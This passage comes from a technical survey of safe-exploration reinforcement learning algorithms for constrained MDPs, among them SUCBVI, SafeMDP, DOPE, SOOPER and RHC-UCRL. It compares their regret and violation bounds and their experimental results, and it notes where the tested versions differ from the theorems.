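
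Their SUCBVI algorithm replaces pessimism about cost with optimism. Before each episode it does the following:

1. Lower each state's average cost by the confidence radius, and mark the state as unsafe only if the result is still above τ.
2. Working backwards, also mark every state in which each available action has led to a marked state at least once.
3. Plan with raised reward estimates, using only actions that haven't led to a marked state. In a marked state, ignore the cost and maximise reward.

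At the start, no states are marked unsafe, so the agent may try everything. With high probability, the marked states are always a subset of the truly unsafe ones, so the best safe policy stays available and the reward bonus doesn't need a factor of 1/d.

Xiong and colleagues bound the total violation by order √(SHK) + S²AH². The first term comes from inaccurate cost estimates. The second comes from transitions the agent has not seen before. There can be at most S²AH of these, and each can cause violations in up to H steps. Ignoring constants, for S = 20, A = 5 and H = 10, the second term is 200,000 and exceeds the first until K reaches 200 million.

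If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least g, the violation from inaccurate estimates stays near S/g. This is because a state that exceeds the limit by g takes about 1/g² visits to identify, and each visit adds g to the total. But in the worst case, any algorithm that learns at a reasonable rate must have a violation of order √(SHK). The two results are compatible because unsafe states in the worst environments can exceed the limit by arbitrarily little.

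*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* extends this to costs that depend on the action and the step as well as the state. Its algorithm, SVAE, is also optimistic about cost. Its regret bound separates the difficulty due to the variance of total reward under safe policies from the difficulty of ruling out unsafe actions.

An action that exceeds the limit by g adds 1/g² to the second quantity. If an action is unsafe only because of where it may lead, the effort for that next state is divided by the probability of reaching it. Suppose both ways out of the market have a cost of 0.9, which is 0.4 over the limit of 0.5. Together they contribute 2/0.4² = 12.5. If the gate is locked on 1% of trips, the figure for the courtyard is 12.5/0.01 = 1,250. So a rare trap is hard to identify even if it is obvious once the agent is in it.

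The constraint can also make it easier to learn about reward. Once the robot has ruled out the courtyard, it always arrives at the square, and its reward no longer depends on the caretaker. If rewards contain no other randomness, the variance is zero and regret grows only as a power of log K in a given environment. A lower bound shows that both sources of difficulty are unavoidable, although for ruling out unsafe actions the upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of about H√S.

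SVAE adapts its reward bonus to the observed variance but doesn't do this for costs. An action that causes a large cost on rare occasions may have had zero cost in every trial so far. The observed variance of its cost is then zero, and a radius based on that variance would make the estimate look precise when it isn't.

The table compares the four algorithms, leaving out constants and logarithms.

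| Algorithm | What the agent knows about safety | Total violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLUCB-QVI | a safe action and its cost in every state | zero | p^1.5 · H³√K/d |
| LSVI-NEW | safe paths with their costs, and all possible next states | zero | p^1.5 · H³√K/d |
| SUCBVI | that a safe policy exists | √(SHK) + S²AH² | H²√(SAK) |
| SVAE | that a safe policy exists | H√(SAK) + S²AH² | at most S√(AH³K) + S²AH² |

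For SUCBVI, the table uses the regret bound from the abstract of Xiong and colleagues' paper. Their theorem gives a bound smaller by a factor of √H, but the algorithm counts visits separately for each step, which supports the larger bound in the abstract.

### Expanding a safe region

SLUCB-QVI and LSVI-NEW can certify untried actions because costs are linear in known features. Other algorithms rely on smoothness, meaning nearby states have similar costs. An early example, SafeOpt (2015), tests one setting of a system at a time, such as the gain of a drone's controller. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) points out that SafeOpt can be simple and have strong guarantees because its decisions don't change the state.

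Suppose the robot is exploring a park where the cost must not exceed 0.5 and changes by at most 0.05 per metre. If measurements show that the cost at one point is at most 0.2, the robot can certify everything within (0.5 − 0.2)/0.05 = 6 metres as safe without going there. It can then measure a point near the edge of this circle and, if the cost there is at most 0.4, certify everything within 2 metres of that point. The safe region therefore grows more slowly where costs are closer to the limit.

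In an environment with states, a low cost is not enough. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, give the example of a rover near a crater on Mars. The crater floor may be flat and harmless, but the rover can't climb back out. Their SafeMDP algorithm therefore adds a state to the safe region only if it passes three tests:

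- Smoothness certifies that its cost is within the limit.
- The agent can reach it in one step from the existing safe region.
- The agent can return from it to the existing safe region through certified states.

The return path may take several steps. LSVI-NEW doesn't need the return test, because its episodes end after H steps and the agent starts again from the first state. A rover on Mars can't be reset this way. When Turchetta and colleagues removed the return test in a simulation with real terrain data, the rover soon got stuck.

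SafeMDP estimates costs with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from nearby measurements and gives a confidence interval for each prediction. The agent uses the unfavourable end of the interval to decide which states are safe to visit. It uses the favourable end to find safe states where a measurement could certify at least one new state as safe, and visits the one with the widest interval.

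With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state. After a finite number of measurements, it has also found every state that it could certify as safe from its starting region with a chosen accuracy ε. The number of measurements grows with the size of the region and roughly with 1/ε². Turchetta and colleagues assume that transitions are known and not random, and that the designer has correctly bounded how fast the cost can change. If the cost in the park can actually rise by 0.1 per metre, the first circle may contain points with a cost of 0.8.

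SafeMDP ignores rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) added them in an algorithm called SNO-MDP. The agent first expands the safe region and then maximises reward inside it with the usual optimistic estimates. Once the region is fixed, uncertainty about safety no longer affects planning.

Mapping the whole region can waste time, so Wachi and Sui also give a test for stopping early. The agent makes a plan using low reward estimates inside the certified region and high ones in places that might still prove safe. If even this plan stays inside the region, nothing outside is worth certifying, and the agent can stop mapping without losing the guarantee of near-optimal reward. A more practical version weights uncertain places by the probability that they are safe. It stops sooner but loses this guarantee. Neither version affects safety.

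### When the safe region is disconnected

Suppose the best delivery routes lie in a second park, across a busy road where every point is over the limit. SafeMDP stops at the kerb, but its exploration still counts as complete because the theorem covers only the region that the agent can certify and safely reach from its start. Wachi and Sui define the best policy with the same restriction, so SNO-MDP can be near-optimal by this definition and still earn far less than a robot that started in the second park, however much data it collects.

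A similar problem occurs without any movement. A drone may be stable with a controller gain between 1 and 3 or between 7 and 9, but crash with any gain between 3 and 7. SafeOpt could test a gain of 8 directly, but it can't certify that gain as safe from measurements between 1 and 3. *GoSafe* (2021) extends SafeOpt and aims to find the best safe policy overall. Any such method needs more information or control, such as a known safe setting in the second region or the ability to abort a test before it does harm.

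Sometimes the region only appears disconnected. If a narrow path between two parks has a cost of 0.48 and the agent's estimates are accurate only to within 0.05, the agent can't certify that the path meets a limit of 0.5. Unlike a real gap, this one disappears with more accurate measurements, though they take longer.

An agent under an expected-cost limit can get past a real gap if it has some slack, because it can cross the road on a small share of its trips and learn what lies beyond. Limits on single steps are meant to prevent such crossings.

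## What simulations and robot experiments show

The regret bounds for zero-violation algorithms often become informative only after millions of episodes. Simulations provide some evidence of how the algorithms perform in shorter runs. The earliest simulations use environments with so few states that the agent can count its visits to each. More recent work replaces the counts with a learned model, which makes it possible to train a simulated walking robot or a real miniature race car, but the proofs need stronger assumptions.

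### Tests in small environments

Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with OptCMDP, AlwaysSafe and OptPess-LP, averaging the results over 20 runs. Their first environment has three states, episodes of six steps and a cost limit of 3. The second is the media-streaming task that Kalagarla and colleagues later used for Safe PSRL. Each episode has ten steps, and the limit is an average of five uses of the fast service per episode. The device's buffer holds up to 20 packets, so there are 21 states. The baseline's expected cost is a fifth of the limit, or 0.6 in the first environment and 1 in the second. A third test involved managing an inventory.

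DOPE stayed within the limit, whereas OptCMDP, which lowers its cost estimates, exceeded it. DOPE also had much lower regret than OptPess-LP, which kept running the baseline for a very long time.

Yu and colleagues later compared DOPE+ with DOPE on a variant of the three-state problem with episodes of H = 30 steps. At each step the agent can act, which has a cost of 1 and a reward of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 depending on the state, or pass, which has neither. The agent moves to the next state with probability 0.8 if it acts and 0.2 if it passes. The cost limit is 18 per episode, so the agent may act on 60% of steps on average, and the baseline's cost is 15. On average over five runs of 200,000 episodes, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE and neither algorithm exceeded the limit.

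This result is weaker than it looks because the plots leave out the baseline phase. They begin only when each algorithm's linear program has a solution. The comparison therefore doesn't test one of the main theoretical advantages of DOPE+, which is a shorter baseline phase.

The other reason is the size of the penalties. Because the limit of 18 covers all 30 steps, the linear program has no solution until the penalty falls below 0.6 on at least some steps. With the constants from the proof, this would take DOPE+ about 100 billion episodes and DOPE with the repaired penalty at least 2.7 million. DOPE would leave the baseline first. The tested version of DOPE+ must therefore have used a much smaller penalty than the theorem requires.

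The number of runs also limits what such tests can show about safety. If an algorithm had a 10% chance of breaking the limit in each run, there would be a 12% chance that 20 runs would all be safe, and a 59% chance that five would. The proofs are much better evidence for a small failure probability, provided that the program uses the penalties from the proof.

### How long the baseline phase would take

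The formulas for the baseline phase help explain why OptPess-LP did badly. The table applies them to the three test settings, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Test | OptPess-LP | DOPE | DOPE+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states, H = 6, d = 2.4 | 29,000 | 4,100 | 680 |
| Media streaming, H = 10, d = 4 | 46 million | 550,000 | 55,000 |
| Three states, H = 30, d = 3 | 15 million | 1.6 million | 54,000 |

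For media streaming, DOPE's formula gives S²AH⁴/d² = 21² · 2 · 10⁴/4², or about 550,000 episodes. DOPE+ has H³ in place of H⁴, which makes the phase a tenth as long. An appendix to the DOPE paper gives the baseline's cost as 0.5 instead of 1, which would reduce DOPE's figure only to about 440,000.

How long 550,000 episodes take depends on the application. They contain 5.5 million decisions, which a base station making 100 decisions per second would complete in about 15 hours. A delivery robot that makes 50 trips a day would need 30 years for the same number of episodes, and three years for the 55,000 episodes of DOPE+.

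The actual phase could be longer or shorter than these figures, because the formulas leave out constants and some of the task's structure. The constants make it longer. With DOPE's repaired penalty, δ = 0.01 and a run of ten million episodes, the baseline would have to visit each common combination of buffer level and step about six million times. The formula also allows any of the 21 buffer levels to follow any other, so the task's structure can shorten the phase. If the level changes by at most one packet per step, only three levels can come next. DOPE's original penalty accounts for this, and the leading term then falls by a factor of seven, to about 79,000.

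The formulas also give a sufficient number of baseline episodes, not a necessary one, so an agent that checks before every episode whether the linear program has a solution may be able to leave the baseline earlier. The calculation therefore shows that long episodes and small margins increase the number of baseline episodes the formulas require, and that DOPE+ should scale better with H. It doesn't show that the algorithms are useless in practice, or that an engineer can use them with the proven constants.

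A less cautious baseline usually earns more reward, but its smaller margin makes the phase longer. In the streaming task, raising the baseline's cost from 1 to 3 halves the margin d and lengthens DOPE's phase from 550,000 to 2.2 million episodes. Because the phase is four times as long, its total loss falls only if the loss per episode drops to less than a quarter of what it was.

### Learned models instead of visit counts

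Visit counts are of little use to an agent that observes continuous quantities such as position and speed. It can instead learn a function f that predicts the next state from the current state and action, apart from random noise. For every state and action, the learned model gives a best prediction μ and an uncertainty σ. The agent treats every function within a confidence radius βσ of μ as plausible, where the multiplier β depends on δ.

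With a Gaussian process, σ behaves much like a radius based on visit counts. Suppose the uncertainty starts at 1 everywhere and the observation noise is also 1. After N visits to one point, the uncertainty there is 1/√(N + 1), or about 0.1 after 100 visits and 0.05 after 400. The visits also reduce the uncertainty at similar points, but at a point whose value has a correlation of 0.9 with the first, they alone cannot reduce it below about 0.44.

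For larger problems, researchers usually train several neural networks on the same data and use the disagreement between their predictions as σ. The predictions tend to be similar where there is a lot of data and to differ elsewhere.

The safety proofs require the model to be calibrated: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function must lie within the radius at all states and actions, throughout learning. In an environment with a finite number of states, this follows from counting independent observations. For a Gaussian process, it follows from a known bound on the true function's complexity. For neural networks, it is an assumption. All the networks can make the same mistake in a region without data, and they then disagree little, so the radius is too small. Engineers can adjust σ until it matches the errors on recorded data, but this doesn't test the model where the agent has never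 been.

The regret bounds depend on the information gain Γ instead of the number of states and actions. Γ measures how much the observations could reveal about f. It grows slowly with the number of episodes if f is smooth, and faster if f can change abruptly.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) combines a calibrated model with optimism about the unknown dynamics and pessimism about the safety constraints. The agent first explores without regard to reward, so it may earn little before it finds a good policy.

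### SOOPER: switching to the baseline during an episode

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) proposed SOOPER, an algorithm that earns reward while it explores. Its baseline policy, which they call the prior policy, comes from a simulator or recorded data. They assume this policy is safe under every model that is plausible at the start. To obtain one from a simulator, they vary physical properties such as pole length and penalise actions whose outcomes differ between the variants.

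DOPE chooses one policy for a whole episode, whereas SOOPER can switch to the baseline at any step. The exploring policy first proposes an action. The agent takes it only if

(cost so far) + γᵗ · Q(s,a) < τ,

where Q(s,a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a in state s and following the baseline from then on. Otherwise the baseline chooses the action. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. To compute Q, the agent simulates the baseline in the learned model and adds a penalty proportional to σ at every step, much as OptPess-LP adds a penalty based on visit counts.

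The exploring policy learns in simulated episodes, each of which ends as soon as the agent would have to switch to the baseline. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the baseline would earn from that point, so it learns to avoid the switch wherever it can safely earn more than the baseline. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one with a single reward, so SOOPER needs no multiplier.

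At every simulated step, the agent also receives an intrinsic reward proportional to σ. As usual, this bonus makes the agent explore places that might have high rewards. It also leads the agent to places where better data would lower Q and allow more actions. OPB's enlarged reward bonus has both effects too.

### What the SOOPER theorem covers

Wendl and colleagues state that every episode has an expected cost of at most τ and that the regret over K episodes is of order Γ^3.5 · √K, both with probability at least 1 − δ. They assume Gaussian noise, a calibrated model, a safe baseline, and known bounds on how fast the dynamics, rewards and costs can change.

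The safety result doesn't follow from the switching rule when outcomes are random, because the rule uses the cost that has actually occurred. In the courtyard example, the gate is locked on 30% of trips, and the cost limit here is 0.6. The courtyard costs 0.2, and the next leg costs 0.9 if the gate is locked and otherwise 0.1 by the baseline's footpath. The robot knows these numbers exactly, and we ignore discounting. At the depot, the expected total cost is 0.54, which is below the limit, so the rule allows the courtyard.

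If the gate was open, the robot has incurred a cost of only 0.2 when it reaches the square, so the rule also allows a faster second leg that costs 0.35. These trips cost 0.55 in total and the others cost 1.1, so the average is 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 1.1 = 0.715, which is over the limit. The rule lets the robot use the allowance left over when the gate was open, but that allowance was needed to offset the trips on which the gate was locked. Gaussian noise can have the same effect if it can push the agent into a region where costs are much higher.

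The problem disappears if the outcomes of actions are certain and is small if they are nearly certain. A sound rule would track expected extra cost instead. The baseline costs 0.2 from the depot, so the robot has an allowance of 0.4. Choosing the courtyard uses 0.54 − 0.2 = 0.34 of it. The faster second leg would use another 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25, so the robot would have to take the footpath, and the expected cost would stay at 0.54.

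The regret bound is informative only for extremely long runs. It grows more slowly than the number of episodes, K, only if Γ grows more slowly than K^(1/7). This condition holds for very smooth functions, but even if Γ were log K, the bound without its constants would exceed K until about two billion episodes. The experiments are far shorter, so the theorem doesn't explain SOOPER's good results in them.

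The tested program also differs from the algorithm in the theorem:

| Part of the algorithm | In the main theorem | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty σ | from a calibrated model with a known complexity bound | disagreement between neural networks |
| Penalty on uncertain costs | fixed by a formula | set by the researchers |
| Rewards and costs | known | learned |
| Exploring policy | the best one in the learned model | the result of a fixed number of training updates |

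An appendix explains how to extend the proof to learned rewards and costs, but the other differences remain. The penalty formula can give very large values. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, costs up to 1, noise of 0.1 and β = 1, it multiplies σ by about 3,000, so a prediction that is uncertain by 0.001 would add 3 to the cost of every step.

### Simulated robots and a real race car

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including swinging up a pole on a cart, making a humanoid walk and driving a race car past obstacles. They trained each baseline in a simulator with slightly wrong physics, then continued training it in the correct one. For the car, the first simulator ignored the forces between the tyres and the ground.

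Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three methods that started from the same baseline. Like SOOPER, SAILR falls back on a safe policy, while CRPO and a standard multiplier method do not guarantee safety during learning. In most of the tests, the researchers estimated each policy's cost from 128 episodes and repeated the training five times. SOOPER's highest recorded average cost stayed within the limit on all five tasks. On each task, it earned the most reward, or about as much as the best, among the methods that stayed within the limit.

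SOOPER also stayed within the cost limit when the agent's only input was small greyscale images of the cart and pole, and when the baseline came from two million recorded steps of a navigation task instead of a simulator.

Wendl and colleagues ran the hardware test on a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Hitting a tyre has a cost that rises with the car's kinetic energy, and leaving the permitted area also has a cost. The baseline came from a simulator, and the car continued to learn from its own drives. Averaged over five training runs, its reward roughly doubled and its cost stayed within the limit throughout. In a second test, they trained the baseline on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car, about ten minutes of driving. SOOPER again improved on the baseline without exceeding the cost limit.

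This is good evidence that the approach can work outside a simulator. But the result concerns average cost, so the car may still have touched a tyre. The average over five training runs can also be within the limit even if one run went over it.

### Removing pessimism and optimism

Wendl and colleagues then changed parts of SOOPER one at a time. On the cart-and-pole task, a larger penalty on uncertain costs made the agent meet the limit more reliably but reduced its reward modestly, by much less than the proven bounds for tabular algorithms might suggest. The modest loss is plausible because the researchers varied a penalty they had chosen themselves instead of the one from the theorem.

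The agent did best with an intrinsic reward of intermediate size. If the reward was too small, the agent didn't gather the data it needed to show that better policies were safe, and if it was too large, the agent spent too much time in places that were merely unfamiliar. The exact size mattered less in longer runs, because excessive early exploration took up a smaller share of the episodes.

Ending simulated episodes early was also important, because it led the agent to rely on the baseline less and less as training went on. Without it, the agent kept proposing actions that forced a switch to the baseline, and its costs stayed high in the cart-and-pole and race-car tasks.

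Another test shows that a good baseline can also help the agent learn. The researchers made the goal in a navigation task harder to find by halving its radius from 0.3 to 0.15. SOOPER started from a policy trained on the larger goal. A version of SAILR started exploring from the same policy but braked whenever it had to intervene. It also respected the limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Agents that had to learn their exploring policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes. A do-nothing baseline can therefore keep the agent safe without making the goal easier to find.

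SOOPER was also robust to some violations of its assumptions. Wendl and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, although the baselines had been trained without such errors. The agent still met the limit on all five tasks, with no drop in performance. It also reached similar final rewards when starting from any of three baselines with different levels of caution. All the baselines in these tests were cautious enough to be safe in the changed environment, so the tests don't show what happens when a baseline is unsafe there.

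### An adversary that influences the dynamics

In all these experiments, the environment may be unknown, but it doesn't respond strategically. When a self-driving car merges into a busy lane, other drivers may respond by blocking it or speeding up. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, model this with an adversary whose action, together with the agent's, determines the next state. The agent looks for a policy that maximizes its worst-case reward against the adversary while keeping its worst-case cost within the limit.

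The algorithm, RHC-UCRL, subtracts a large penalty when the policy exceeds the cost limit and adds no bonus for staying below it. An ordinary multiplier doesn't work here because the adversary that most reduces reward may differ from the one that most increases cost. For example, one driver might delay the car by refusing to let it in, while another causes hard braking by cutting in front of it. A planner that uses a multiplier to combine reward and cost into one objective accounts only for the single adversary that makes that objective worst.

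Before each episode, RHC-UCRL chooses the agent's policy using the most favourable plausible model for both reward and safety, then chooses the adversary's policy using the least favourable one. The agent is therefore optimistic about cost, as in OptCMDP, and only the adversary's policy is chosen pessimistically. The algorithm needs no baseline, but it doesn't achieve anytime satisfaction. Ganguly and colleagues prove that regret and positive violation both grow more slowly than K if the model is calibrated and easy enough to learn, and they leave zero violation to future work.

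The violation bound covers the adversary that the algorithm selects in each episode. This fits a simulator in which the designer controls both sides. It is less useful on a real road, where other drivers choose their own actions and may respond in a way the algorithm didn't select.

The bounds also contain a factor of C^H, where C depends on how much the next state changes when the current state and actions change slightly. If C is 2, the factor is about 1,000 for ten steps and has 151 digits for 500 steps. A full episode in one of the test environments lasts 500 steps, and at that length the theorem places no useful limit on the number of unsafe episodes.

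RHC-UCRL performed much better in simulations than its bounds suggest. Ganguly and colleagues tested it on balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a pendulum upright, while an adversary disturbed the motion at every step. With the pole, the agent's reward approached the maximum of 500 after about 4,000 episodes, and its cost stayed below the limit of 30. With the pendulum, its cost also stayed within the limit, and its reward levelled off after about 1,000 episodes.

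The only comparison was with RH-UCRL, an earlier algorithm that ignores the constraint. With the pole, RH-UCRL earned slightly less than RHC-UCRL and broke the limit persistently after about 1,000 episodes. With the pendulum, it earned more but stayed over the limit throughout. These results show that robustness to an adversary doesn't provide safety by itself, but they don't show whether RHC-UCRL does better than other algorithms that account for the constraint. Ganguly and colleagues also set the penalty by hand, at 30 for the pole and 50 for the pendulum, whereas the theorem requires it to grow with the number of episodes.
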